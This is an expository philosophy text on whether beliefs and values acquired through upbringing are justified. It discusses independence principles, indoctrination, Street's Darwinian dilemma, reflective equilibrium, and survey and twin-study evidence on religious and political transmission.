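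But the weaker principle may be too lenient with some people. Imagine a woman who knows that she would have had another religion if she had grown up elsewhere, but has never thought about whether other upbringings are as good as hers. She has no independent reason to think she is mistaken, so she may stay as confident as before. Her sister has travelled and found that people in other countries are just as thoughtful and well informed. Vavova's reasoning about Cohen implies that the sister should become less confident. It seems odd that the first woman may keep her confidence because she was less curious. Vavova could answer that failing to investigate is a different fault from responding wrongly to the evidence one has.

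Silva would give the incurious sister less protection. He argues that learning about a disconnected etiology can alone reduce a person's justification, when nothing else she knows removes the worry. He observes that someone like Reggie would be reasonable, in the sense of blameless, if he became slightly less sure that God exists. Silva thinks we have to explain this by accepting that Reggie has lost some justification. White's supporters might say instead that Reggie would be blameless only because he had been innocently misled about what counts as a reason, but Silva finds this explanation inadequate. Vavova's principle probably gives the same result in Reggie's case, because he has no reason to think his community better informed than the others. The two views differ over believers who know less about the alternatives.

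### Beliefs that support all the others

Vavova illustrates the difference between the two principles by imagining that everything Cohen believes rests on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction. He can't assess this belief independently, because setting it aside would mean setting aside everything else. Under the stronger principle, he must lose confidence because he has no independent support for the belief, even though he had no way of getting any. Vavova's principle doesn't require him to revise it, because he has no independent reason to think he is mistaken.

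She adds that he may still have something to worry about. Her principle covers particular mistakes, and she leaves open what to do about the possibility of being wrong about everything. She does so because, she argues, something can be evidence only against a background of beliefs we take for granted. If Cohen took nothing for granted, he would have no reason to believe that he had ever been to Oxford, let alone that Oxford might have misled him.

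This is a good reason to limit a principle about evidence, but the limit has the awkward consequence that a belief becomes safer the more of a person's other beliefs depend on it. A sect could exploit this by teaching children to derive everything they know from its central doctrine. Religious and political convictions are also much more likely than views about the analytic/synthetic distinction to support a large part of what someone believes.

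In practice, though, hardly anyone's beliefs all rest on a single foundation. A devout woman knows what her neighbours believe, who taught her to read, and that children usually adopt their parents' religion. She knows these things independently of her creed, and they are enough for her to start asking how reliable her upbringing was. So very few actual convictions escape scrutiny because of Vavova's silence. It would be an evasion only if someone used it to excuse a belief they could examine.

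In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what a person should do about her most basic assumptions. He asks why he believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. It has risen on thousands of previous days, but that is a reason only if the future will be like the past. The past successes of Occam's Razor, the rule that favours the simplest explanation of what we observe, don't guarantee that it will work tomorrow either. Yudkowsky accepts that justification at this level is unavoidably circular. He denies that this puts anything beyond question, and wants people to hold nothing back when they criticize their own ways of criticizing.

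White permits people to endorse their own reasoning from within, and this adds the condition that they first make a serious attempt to find fault with it. It also gives the Cohen of the upside-down pyramid a way to test his belief. He can use the belief and everything that rests on it to look for signs that it is wrong, such as failed predictions or conclusions that contradict each other.

However, bad assumptions can also survive such an inspection. Someone who expects the future to be *unlike* the past can admit that this expectation has always failed and conclude that it will therefore probably succeed next time. A believer who learned her standards of evidence from her church may find that the church meets them. So passing the inspection is only weak evidence that a way of thinking is sound, while failing is much stronger evidence that it is unsound, because a way of thinking that fails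 by its own standards has little to support it.

### How much to set aside

Believers whose other beliefs don't all rest on their convictions still need to know how much to set aside. Vavova acknowledges that philosophers have more work to do on what counts as independent. If a Christian sets aside her belief in God but keeps her belief that the Bible is the word of God, she will soon believe in God again. If she also sets aside her views about scripture, religious experience, morality and whom to trust, she may have too little left to reach any verdict.

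According to Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, even Christensen's phrase "the reasoning behind your initial belief" is ambiguous. It could refer to a particular episode of reasoning or to a type of reasoning. If it refers to the episode, the woman who got $43 for her share of the bill may redo the sum and rely on the new result. If it refers to the type, she must set aside the new calculation too.

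The narrower reading seems sensible for arithmetic, since someone who has slipped once probably won't make the same slip again, but it works less well for priming. Vavova points out in her thesis that a primed subject who goes back to the data will always find them compelling in exactly the same way. If an upbringing affects people as priming does, a believer learns very little about its influence by going through the familiar arguments for her creed again, and she needs to set aside that whole type of reasoning.

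The natural rule of setting aside whatever the suspected fault would have affected can't be quite right either. It works in the drug trial, where Christensen sets aside his algebra but keeps his memory of the recordings because the drug doesn't affect memory. But if your friend really did put your brain in a vat yesterday, you never heard her confess, so under this rule you would set aside her confession too. You would then have no reason to worry, although you obviously do. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives further counterexamples, both to Christensen's principle and to a revised version that applies more widely, and defends a third formulation meant to avoid them.

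### Indoctrination

In *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) think that the charge "you only believe that because of how you grew up" often expresses a suspicion of indoctrination. They imagine Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s, who preaches that women's suffrage goes against God's plan. A radical aunt once interested him in the feminist writer Margaret Fuller, but he dropped the subject after his seminary teachers chastised him for it. When the aunt tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because he learned as a child to regard patriarchy as natural, she means that people trained him to believe it in a way that made him unable to question it, not that he acquired the belief by chance.

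They call this training indoctrination, and list five practices that are typical of it:

- *Deterrence*: teachers discourage pupils from asking critical questions or considering reasons for doubt.
- *Allegiance-building*: they present the belief as a matter of loyalty to a group.
- *Credibility-prejudicing*: they teach pupils to trust people who share the belief and distrust people who reject it.
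- *Affective conditioning*: they train pupils to feel proud of accepting the belief and ashamed or afraid of rejecting it.
- *Repetition*: they repeat the belief far more often than ordinary learning requires.

Indoctrination is a matter of degree, and teachers can practise it without meaning to. A religious community that shuts out other sources of information may use all five practices, while a graduate school full of like-minded scholars may use some of them mildly. A father who sternly tells his toddler not to touch the stove isn't indoctrinating her in the objectionable sense, even if he frightens her. She is too young to follow his reasons, and the warning won't stop her from learning to reason later. Telling a child that people who give up their faith go to hell is different, because it discourages her from examining her faith when she is old enough to do so.

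DiPaolo and Simpson argue that indoctrination, in the settings where people typically use it, is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces more false beliefs than true ones. They think that everyone should agree with this, whatever their own convictions. A Christian, for example, will believe that most of the comprehensive worldviews people acquire through indoctrination are false, because most of them aren't Christian. So if she finds out that her own teachers indoctrinated her, her own beliefs give her reason to become less confident in what they taught her. DiPaolo and Simpson compare her to a reader who sees a headline about a politician's enormous advertising bill, becomes 90 per cent confident that it is true, and then discovers that it came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The reader should now think that the headline is probably false, rather than merely ignore it.

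The comparison with *The Onion* is too strong if there are many rival creeds. Suppose that ten incompatible creeds rely equally on indoctrination, have equal numbers of followers, and exactly one is true. Nine out of ten indoctrinated believers are then wrong, but someone who picked one of the ten creeds at random would be just as likely to be wrong. A believer who learns that her teachers indoctrinated her should therefore stop treating her upbringing as evidence for her creed, but she has no reason to think her creed less likely than any of the other nine. DiPaolo and Simpson say that their argument would mostly hold if indoctrination were merely unreliable, since people would still have to revise their beliefs, though by less.

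The Christian might also object that Christian indoctrination shouldn't be grouped with the other kinds, because Christian teachers pass on the truth. A requirement of independence would rule out this objection unless she can point to some other difference between Christian teachers and the rest, because it relies on the belief she is supposed to be checking.

DiPaolo and Simpson broadly follow Vavova in requiring independent evidence of error, but they think she makes the error sound too ordinary. Vavova describes people as going wrong simply because they are fallible, whereas indoctrination exploits that fallibility and interferes with people's ability to correct themselves. For the same reason, they doubt that telling a devout person to consider how many intelligent people disagree with her helps much. She will probably think she already has, and her creed may have taught her to think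 poorly of those who disagree.

DiPaolo and Simpson recommend that she investigate her education instead. She can ask relatives and former teachers what they remember, revisit her old school, compare her memories with those of people from other communities, or live somewhere else for a time. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom they quote, grew up in a deeply racist community and left it at eighteen. After leaving, he came to see that the people he had most trusted had taught him dangerous falsehoods, and he felt bitterly betrayed. DiPaolo and Simpson admit that she may find nothing, because the most effective indoctrination hides the evidence that it took place.

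Their account fits Ernest and Buchanan better than it fits Reggie, whose community may have welcomed his questions and never threatened him with hell. If Reggie has a reason to doubt his upbringing, it is probably the more general one that Vavova describes.

### Influences that push one way

In *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015), Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures draw attention to influences that push people towards a particular answer. These differ from influences that only make people careless. A tired juror is more likely to make mistakes of every kind, whereas a juror who is fond of the defendant is more likely to acquit a guilty person.

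The direction of an influence affects which beliefs it should cast doubt on. Suppose that, without the influence of her upbringing, a woman would answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer was correct. Her upbringing makes her answer "yes" on half the occasions when she would otherwise have answered "no". She therefore says "yes" 90 per cent of the time if that is the correct answer, and 60 per cent of the time if it is not. If she had no opinion to begin with and now believes "yes", she should be only 60 per cent confident (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

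If she finds herself believing "no", she should be 80 per cent confident, because she reaches that answer 40 per cent of the time when it is correct and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't (0.4 ÷ 0.5). She should have been just as confident if her upbringing hadn't pushed her at all. Her upbringing therefore gives her a reason to doubt the belief it favours, but not a belief she reached in spite of it.

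So a lifelong Presbyterian has more reason to worry about a Presbyterian childhood than Hume did, since Hume gave up the religion he grew up with. But to make this judgment, people have to know which way their upbringing pushed them. Strict religious parents can drive their children towards atheism, and a rebellious son who is proud of resisting his upbringing may be a product of it.

In the earlier version of the priming experiment, all the primed subjects reached one conclusion and all the unprimed subjects reached the opposite one. There too, if the experimenters had told a subject which conclusion the priming favoured, he could have worked out whether he had been primed without looking at the data again.

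### Treating one's own reasoning as an instrument

The priming calculation treats a person's judgment much like a thermometer reading, which counts for less if the thermometer may be faulty. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield (2025) asks whether people can coherently treat their own reasoning this way.

The idea works well for eyesight. Suppose you are 50 per cent confident that the wall in the next room is red. You go in, the wall looks red, and your confidence rises. Then someone tells you that in these conditions your colour vision is no better than chance. You should go back to 50 per cent, or to 80 if you had started at 80, and Bayes' rule gives the same result. In general, learning that an instrument is no better than chance should return you to the confidence you had before you used it.

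Reasoning is harder to fit into this account. Schoenfield adapts Elga's example of the pilot who may have hypoxia. A cargo pilot flying to Philadelphia learns that her employer would now prefer her to deliver the goods to Los Angeles. At first she is 50 per cent confident that she has enough fuel to get there. She reads the gauges, reasons from the readings, and rationally becomes confident that she does. Then ground control tells her that she has hypoxia, and that pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance at evaluating such readings. She is in fact well, but she has every reason to trust ground control. Many philosophers think that she should go back to 50 per cent.

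But an ideal Bayesian would have worked out before take-off how likely she was to have enough fuel given any set of readings. She wouldn't have treated the state of her brain during the flight as relevant, since hypoxia doesn't use up fuel. So if she simply followed Bayes' rule, she would ignore ground control's warning and stay confident.

One possible solution is to treat the pilot's reasoning as another instrument. The gauge readings alone would leave her 50 per cent confident that she has enough fuel, and her confidence would rise only when she noticed that she had concluded "these readings show that I have enough fuel". The warning about hypoxia would then cancel the effect of that conclusion, as it does with eyesight. But Schoenfield finds a contradiction. If the readings alone should leave the pilot at 50 per cent, then they don't show that she has enough fuel, and her conclusion is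 false. If she understood this, she couldn't reach that conclusion.

Schoenfield tentatively suggests that a person has two kinds of confidence. One is the opinion she would give immediately, and the other is the opinion she would reach after careful reflection. The pilot has no immediate opinion about what the gauges show, but she normally treats her reflective opinion as an expert's and adopts it once she has worked it out. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops treating that opinion as an expert's and goes back to having no opinion. Schoenfield presents this as what people do when they lose confidence in their reasoning, without claiming that an ideally rational person would have to do the same. *More Hope for Conciliationism* also treats it as an open question whether evidence about one's own reasoning should change one's beliefs about anything else.

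Schoenfield's paper begins with the charge that someone is an atheist only because atheists raised them. The pilot has an advantage over people who face such a charge. Before she looked at the gauges, she had an estimate that the hypoxia had not affected, and she can return to it. Someone who has believed in God since early childhood may have no estimate that their upbringing did not affect. If they discount all their reasoning since then, they may only return to a prior that the same upbringing gave them.

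## Values that rest on reflection, not on their source

Upbringing may give someone the wrong starting point for working out whether God exists, which is a serious difficulty, but it is less obvious that there is a wrong starting point for working out what to care about.

Suppose Marco grew up in a family whose members always put one another first, and he still thinks he should favour a relative over a stranger. Realists about value believe that some things are right or good whatever anyone thinks of them, even after reflection. If they are correct, there is a fact about how much Marco owes his relatives, and his parents may have misled him if they didn't know it. Antirealists believe that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. On one such view, what Marco owes his relatives depends on what he would still care about after thinking it through, and there is no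 further fact that his parents could have missed.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't give a good account of how evolution has affected our values. She starts with judgments that people make in nearly every time and place: that survival is worth pursuing, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return help we receive. Hardly anyone believes the reverse, such as that a person's kindness is a reason to harm him. Creatures with those reversed values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to treat help from another chimpanzee as a reason to help in return.

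Street thinks natural selection shaped simple tendencies, such as an unreflective pull towards feeding one's young, and that these influenced the moral judgments people later made in words. She doesn't suppose that people inherit the judgments themselves in their genes. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, we would probably think differently about infanticide. She admits that this history is speculative and asks only what would follow if it were roughly right.

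Realists then have to say how selection is related to the independent truths they believe in. One answer is that there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. Since there are vastly more possible values than true ones, most of ours would probably be false.

A realist may object that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she argues that we can only test a value against our other values and the non-moral facts. If natural selection distorted our values in general, it also distorted the ones we use for testing. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

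Realists can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize evaluative truths. Street calls this the tracking account and considers it a worse scientific hypothesis than what she calls the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, the judgment that we should return favours works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The judgment connects a situation with a response that helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it would have done so whether or not it was true.

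The rival explanation is simpler, since it needs no independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because an animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but a moral truth can't physically harm an animal that fails to notice it. Finally, it explains more. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which makes sense if favouring kin and likely helpers was useful. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can't explain it by saying that our ancestors saw that it was right.

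Some realists identify evaluative facts with ordinary natural facts, which can affect survival. Street thinks these realists still face the same problem, because they must explain how we came to identify goodness with the right natural facts when our attitudes could so easily have led us to pick others.

Pain looks like a better example for realists, because it seems bad whatever anyone believes about it. Street answers with a smaller dilemma. If "pain" means a type of sensation that we might have enjoyed, evolution explains why we dislike it without assuming that it is bad. If "pain" means a sensation that the sufferer immediately dislikes, its badness depends on an attitude. The second option is less damaging to realists who claim only that pain is bad independently of anyone's *judgments* about it, since they can admit that a sensation nobody minded wouldn't be pain.

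### From natural selection to upbringing

Street says that her dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian". A similar one arises for any cause that meets two conditions. The cause must have shaped our values so extensively that we would have to become sceptics if its influence were distorting, and science must be able to explain that influence better than a tracking account can. Culture and upbringing are obvious candidates. Street suggests that they, more than genes, explain why one person makes a given moral judgment and another doesn't. Evolution may explain why nearly all parents care about their children, but Marco's upbringing better explains why he puts his cousins before strangers when his neighbour doesn't.

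A single upbringing, though, probably does not meet Street's first condition. Evolution has influenced everyone's values, so nobody has an uninfluenced set to compare them with. Marco's family influenced only some of his, and he can examine what it taught him using the many values he shares with people who grew up quite differently, such as a dislike of cruelty. Street's second condition is also harder for an upbringing to meet. Parents and teachers sometimes give children reasons, and a realist could say that some traditions passed on their opposition to slavery partly because people in them had seen what was wrong with it. Street would answer that their sympathies and circumstances best explain what they "saw", without any appeal to independent moral truth, but she would have to show this case by case.

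Vavova's reply, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), applies even to influences that affect all our values. She asks what we may rely on when we judge whether evolution has misled us about morality. If we must set aside every moral belief, as the independence requirement seems to demand, we have no idea what morality is like, so we can't tell whether evolution led us away from it. In terms of Street's comparison, a sailor who has no idea where Bermuda is can't say that the wind has blown him off course. If we may keep some moral beliefs, such as that suffering is bad and children matter, selection seems to have pushed us towards quite a few truths.

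This defeats the claim that evolution gives us positive evidence that our values are mistaken. But it doesn't give us evidence that they are right, and Street thinks the odds are against us. She compares realists who trust their values with someone who buys a lottery ticket and assumes he has won. Realists can answer that we know enough about lotteries to give every ticket the same chance, but have no reason to give every possible morality the same chance. "Agony is bad" and "a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it" are both possible views, but it would be strange to begin by treating them as equally likely.

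*Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) defends realism by considering separately what follows if a particular normative claim is true and what follows if it is false. One such claim could be that pain is usually bad. If it is true, evolution gave us many true values by making us dislike pain, even though it selected for survival. If it is false, many of our values are wrong, and a realist should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had. But the argument doesn't remove those worries, since a realist still has to decide whether the claim is true.

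Vavova's reply is less reassuring about a particular inherited value. To ask whether his family taught him to overvalue loyalty, Marco has to set aside only his views about loyalty, and he can rely on the rest of his moral beliefs. So a realist can believe in moral knowledge and still have good reason to doubt some of what her parents taught her.

### Reflective equilibrium

Street's own solution is to give up realism. She thinks evaluative truth depends on the values we have, "however we originally came to have them", so she can accept any scientific explanation of their origins. On this view, we should expect selection and evaluative truth to overlap, because selection helped supply the attitudes that make evaluative judgments true. This is a form of constructivism. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, describe constructivism's core idea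 as the claim that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* traces contemporary constructivism largely to John Rawls, who wanted a basis for just institutions that didn't depend on settling deep metaphysical disagreements. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also described the method used in Street's example of a constructivist view. A person begins with her considered judgments, the ones she makes confidently when she is calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that account for them. If a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either, and she keeps adjusting them until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

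Marco starts with the principle that he should always put a relative's interests before a stranger's. Then he joins a hiring panel at the city hospital, and his cousin applies for a job. Another applicant is much better qualified. Marco is certain that choosing his cousin would be wrong, and more certain of this than of his principle. So he revises the principle to allow favouring relatives with his own time and money, but not with things he looks after on behalf of other people. He then also has to change his mind about letting his brother borrow the hospital's van at weekends, which he had thought harmless.

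Marco still values family loyalty, though in a narrower form. He learned it from his parents, but he has now tested it against other things he cares about, and he could explain to a colleague why he keeps it without mentioning his parents. The same method can also show that an inherited value is mistaken. In Street's example, a man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is mistaken if he would no longer think so in reflective equilibrium. He can be wrong about his own reasons even if there are no independent moral facts.

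For a realist, agreement among values that all came from one upbringing is weak evidence that they are true. A constructivist can be less troubled, because on her view surviving this kind of scrutiny is what makes Marco's values correct for him. She doesn't treat the fit between them as evidence of something else, the way agreement between witnesses is evidence of what happened. But she must insist that the scrutiny be thorough. Rawls wanted people to consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them, so Marco should also hear from those who think a stranger's interests count as much as a cousin's.

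### Starting from somewhere

A person can't put aside all her inherited values and choose again from nothing, as Yudkowsky explains in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He begins with a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion, but the tortoise still doesn't draw it. Achilles can go on adding premises forever without success, because the tortoise lacks the disposition to infer, and a further premise can't supply it.

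Yudkowsky makes the same point about action, using the invented word "fuzzle". A mind might believe that pulling toddlers off train tracks is fuzzle and that a toddler is on the tracks, but it won't act unless it already tends to do what it believes is fuzzle. Proving to it that acting on such beliefs is itself fuzzle wouldn't help, for the same reason, so no argument can give values to something that has none, such as a rock.

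Without some values Marco couldn't have chosen at all, so his parents didn't interfere with an earlier, neutral Marco who would otherwise have chosen better. This answers anyone who objects to inherited values merely because nobody chose them. But it doesn't show that any particular starting values are good, since a child whose parents teach him to enjoy cruelty also has values to start from.

In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), the American philosopher Richard Rorty says that everyone has a "final vocabulary", the words in which they justify their actions and their lives. It is final because, if someone doubts those words, their user can defend them only by using them again. Rorty's "ironist" knows this about her own vocabulary. She worries that her upbringing taught her the wrong one and made her the wrong sort of person, but she can't say what would count as wrong. She reads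 widely and gets to know unfamiliar people and communities so that she doesn't stay stuck with the vocabulary of her childhood.

Rorty's ironist can also be a liberal, which Rorty defines as someone who thinks that cruelty is the worst thing people do. Rorty believes that people can fight and even die for a conviction while knowing that nothing deeper than historical accident produced it. The political philosopher Michael Sandel asked why anyone should stand firmly by convictions that are only relatively valid. Rorty rejects the question because the word "only" implies that convictions could be valid in some better way. His reply is consistent, but a committed fascist could reject the question on the same grounds. Rorty accepts that no neutral argument would refute the fascist, and he hopes that novels and journalism will do more than philosophy to make people notice suffering.

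Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, thought irony was the wrong response. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), he argued that people find the contingency of their outlook disappointing only if they still wish they could have chosen it from all possible outlooks, which nobody can do. Once we fully give up that idea, in his view, we can accept that history made our outlook ours and hold it wholeheartedly.

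Williams had earlier argued, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), that ethical conviction should be understood as confidence. He contrasted this with certainty, which suggests that we have discovered something, and with decision, which suggests that we could have decided otherwise. Confidence is partly a social achievement. Upbringing, institutions and public discussion can strengthen or weaken it, and philosophers can't create it with a proof. It is valuable only if it can coexist with reflection, which Williams knew can be destructive. People who have always judged one another by an ideal of chastity or honour may find, once they think about it, that they can no longer use the word seriously.

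He also thought that some discoveries about a value's history should destroy confidence in it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he considered people who accept an unequal social order because those who benefit from it have taught them to. Their acceptance does nothing to justify the order if it is a product of the power it is supposed to justify. He suggested asking whether they would still accept the order if they understood how they came to accept it. A daughter who believes that women should obey men may well stop believing it when she realizes that her father and brothers taught her this because it suited them. Marco may learn everything about his parents' motives and still care about his cousins. The source of a value therefore matters even when reflection is the test, because it is one of the things to reflect on.

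### Consistent eccentrics

Marco revised his principle because he was surer about the hiring panel than about his family's rule. Luca does the same job but grew up in a town where officials cheated everyone who had no relatives in office. He is surer that refusing work to a cousin would be a betrayal than he is about the hiring panel. He considers the same cases as Marco and concludes that he must be fair to strangers only when no relative needs his help. Both men have thought carefully and reached an equilibrium.

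Some disagreements like this would disappear if people knew more. If Luca learned that favouritism like his had kept the town so corrupt, he might come to agree with Marco. But he could also accept every fact that Marco accepts and still rank loyalty higher. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. He assumed for the purposes of his book that people's principles would either be roughly the same or divide along a few familiar lines. If they divide according to upbringing, people's principles still depend on their upbringing after they reach reflective equilibrium, and this dependence is what troubled Cohen.

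The problem gets worse with people whose values are monstrous. Street discusses several imaginary characters she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, most of them borrowed from other philosophers. One is a Caligula who wants above all to torture people. He knows all the relevant facts, and his values don't conflict, so further reflection would never give him a reason to stop. Another wants only to count blades of grass. On Street's view, Caligula really has most reason to torture people, and the grass-counter to go on counting.

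Kantian constructivists deny that such a Caligula is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* distinguishes their view from the Humean constructivism that Street defends. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity as the source of his reasons, and that consistency then requires him to value everyone else's. If she is right, Caligula's values are inconsistent, and anyone who values anything and reflects well enough will reach the same basic morality, however they grew up. Street doubts that valuing something commits anyone to so much. Caligula can apparently value his own humanity and care nothing for other people's, and it is hard to find a contradiction in his doing so.

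Realists object that Street's view gives the wrong answer about Caligula. Dworkin thought it much more obvious that torture for fun is wrong, whoever does it, than that any theory denying this is true. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, also a realist, described a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought the man was plainly irrational, because agony matters just as much on a Tuesday, and that a view that treats his preferences as merely unusual misses something.

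Street replies that such characters seem irrational partly because we haven't fully imagined them. As Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street considers a version of Parfit's man whose preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged. His earlier selves would have to plot against his Tuesday self to make sure that he suffered. If we picture the man this way, we are objecting to a conflict between his desires, which a constructivist can criticize too. A man with no such conflict would be much stranger, as would a Caligula without any sympathy, shame or wish for company. Street thinks we should picture something more like an alien than a cruel Roman emperor, since the emperor probably had values that his cruelty frustrated.

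Street also denies that her view requires anyone to tolerate Caligula. We have reason to stop him because *we* care about his victims, and his having reason to torture them doesn't weaken ours. We can call him cruel and lock him up, though we can't truthfully tell him that he is overlooking a reason. Street doubts that telling him so would have protected anyone.

Street's main argument for accepting this result, though, is that realism has a worse consequence. Realists can say that Caligula fails to see the truth about value. But he is perfectly coherent, so coherence doesn't protect people from this failure, and our own coherence can't show that we have escaped it. If there are independent truths about value, we may be missing them too. A realist who finds it obvious that torture is wrong will reply that he is surer of this than of Street's estimate of the odds, and that Caligula's confidence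 is no reason to lose his own. Neither side can settle the matter without relying on a judgment that the other rejects.

People like Luca are far more common than coherent Caligulas. If Street is right, Marco can outvote Luca on the hiring panel, but he can't say that Luca's upbringing hid the truth from him. If the realists are right, Marco can say this, but he then needs some reason to think that his own upbringing didn't hide it from him too.

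## How much upbringing changes what people believe

Cohen, Elga and Schoenfield each stipulate, in their examples of twins, coin tosses and communities, that the person would have believed something else if she had grown up elsewhere. This is a factual claim when made about real people, and it could be false. Hume was raised Presbyterian but didn't stay Presbyterian. If most people were like him, Cohen's third premise, that upbringing explains why believers differ, would apply to few of them. Researchers can't raise the same child twice, so they have to estimate what someone would have believed with a different upbringing by comparing different people.

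### Parents and children

The simplest comparison is between children and their own parents. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* uses a 2019 survey of 1,811 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, each paired with one parent. Among the parents, 82 per cent of Protestants, 81 per cent of Catholics and 86 per cent of those with no religion had a teenager who shared their affiliation. Party loyalties matched about as often. Counting people who only leaned towards a party, 81 per cent of Republican parents and 89 per cent of Democratic parents had a teenager who shared their party.

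Parents who care more about passing on their religious views don't seem to be more successful at it. In another Pew survey, from 2022, 70 per cent of white evangelical parents thought it extremely or very important that their children share their religious beliefs, compared with 8 per cent of parents with no religion. Yet the two groups were about equally successful.

Teenagers take on their parents' religious label more often than their parents' devotion. In Pew Research Center's 2019 survey, only 45 per cent of parents who called religion "very important" in their lives had a teenager who agreed, compared with 80 per cent of parents who said it mattered little or not at all. The National Catholic Reporter noted that 43 per cent of all the parents called religion very important, but only 24 per cent of the teenagers did. Counting only labels therefore groups teenagers who call themselves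 Catholic because their families do with convinced believers.

These figures can't show on their own that a different home would have produced a different belief. Some matches would occur by chance. In a country where 80 per cent of people are Catholic and the rest are Protestant, a child and an unrelated adult picked at random would share a religion 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Parents and children may also have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence. And most parents pass on their genes to the children they raise. If some people are born more receptive to religion than others, devout parents will tend to have devout children even if the parents never talk about religion.

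Teenagers have had little chance to leave their parents' religion, but many adults have left the one they were raised in. In a 2015 Pew survey, 79 per cent of adults with a wholly Protestant upbringing were still Protestant. Only 62 per cent of those with a Catholic upbringing were still Catholic, and the same share of those raised without a religion still had none.

Mixed homes produced much less predictable results. Of the adults who grew up with one Catholic parent and one parent without a religion, 32 per cent were Catholic, about half the rate for wholly Catholic homes. Of those with one Protestant and one Catholic parent, 38 per cent became Protestant, 29 per cent became Catholic and 26 per cent had no religion. We would expect this if parents influence belief, but a Catholic who marries outside the faith may have been less devout to begin with.

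### Twins and adopted children

Twin studies try to separate the influence of genes from that of the home. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up together. If identical twins resemble each other more closely than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. In the simplest version, they estimate what share of the differences between people comes from each source:

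genes = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

shared surroundings = 2 × (correlation between fraternal twins) − (correlation between identical twins)

"Shared surroundings" here means anything other than genes that makes twins who grow up together alike, including their parents, church and school. Variation that isn't due to genes or shared surroundings comes from each twin's separate experiences and from measurement error.

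Koenig, McGue and colleagues, in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness*, applied this method to 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of male twins, whose average age was 33. The men rated how religious they were at the time and how religious they had been growing up. For current religiousness, the correlations were 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins, so the formulas attribute 40 per cent of the variation to genes and 22 per cent to shared surroundings. For adolescence, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.59, which gives 20 per cent for genes and 49 per cent for shared surroundings.

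Koenig's team found a sharper contrast when they fitted a fuller statistical model. According to the summary quoted in Discover's *Heritability of religiosity*, the share of variation in religiosity due to genes rose from 12 per cent in adolescence to 44 per cent in adulthood, while the share due to shared surroundings fell from 56 to 18 per cent.

The men were remembering their adolescence many years later, though, and two brothers may give similar answers because they recall the same family going to the same church. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) had better data on the early years, because its younger twins answered questions about politics while they were still growing up. Between the ages of 9 and 17, the influence of the family and other shared surroundings increased markedly, and genes had no detectable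 influence. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among people who had left their parents' home, and it stayed about the same for the rest of adult life. The adults were different twins from the children, so some of the change could be a difference between generations.

One plausible explanation is that adults choose more of their own surroundings. A woman who finds church services dull can stop going, whereas as a girl she went wherever her parents did. Her adult view is still just as much the product of an irrelevant influence, in Vavova's sense, because a temperament she was born with has no more bearing on whether God exists than her parents' creed does.

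How much the home's influence fades also seems to depend on what researchers measure. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) studied American twins and used some additional Australian data. The Wilson Quarterly's *Voting Your Genes* puts the sample at nearly 4,500 pairs, who responded to 28 short phrases such as "school prayer". Genes had an important influence on attitudes and general ideology but a more modest one on party identification. A Danish study, *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society*, similarly found that genes had less influence on social forms of religiousness, such as going to church, than on more personal ones. So people may get their affiliations mainly from their families, while genes may have more influence on their enthusiasm for those affiliations.

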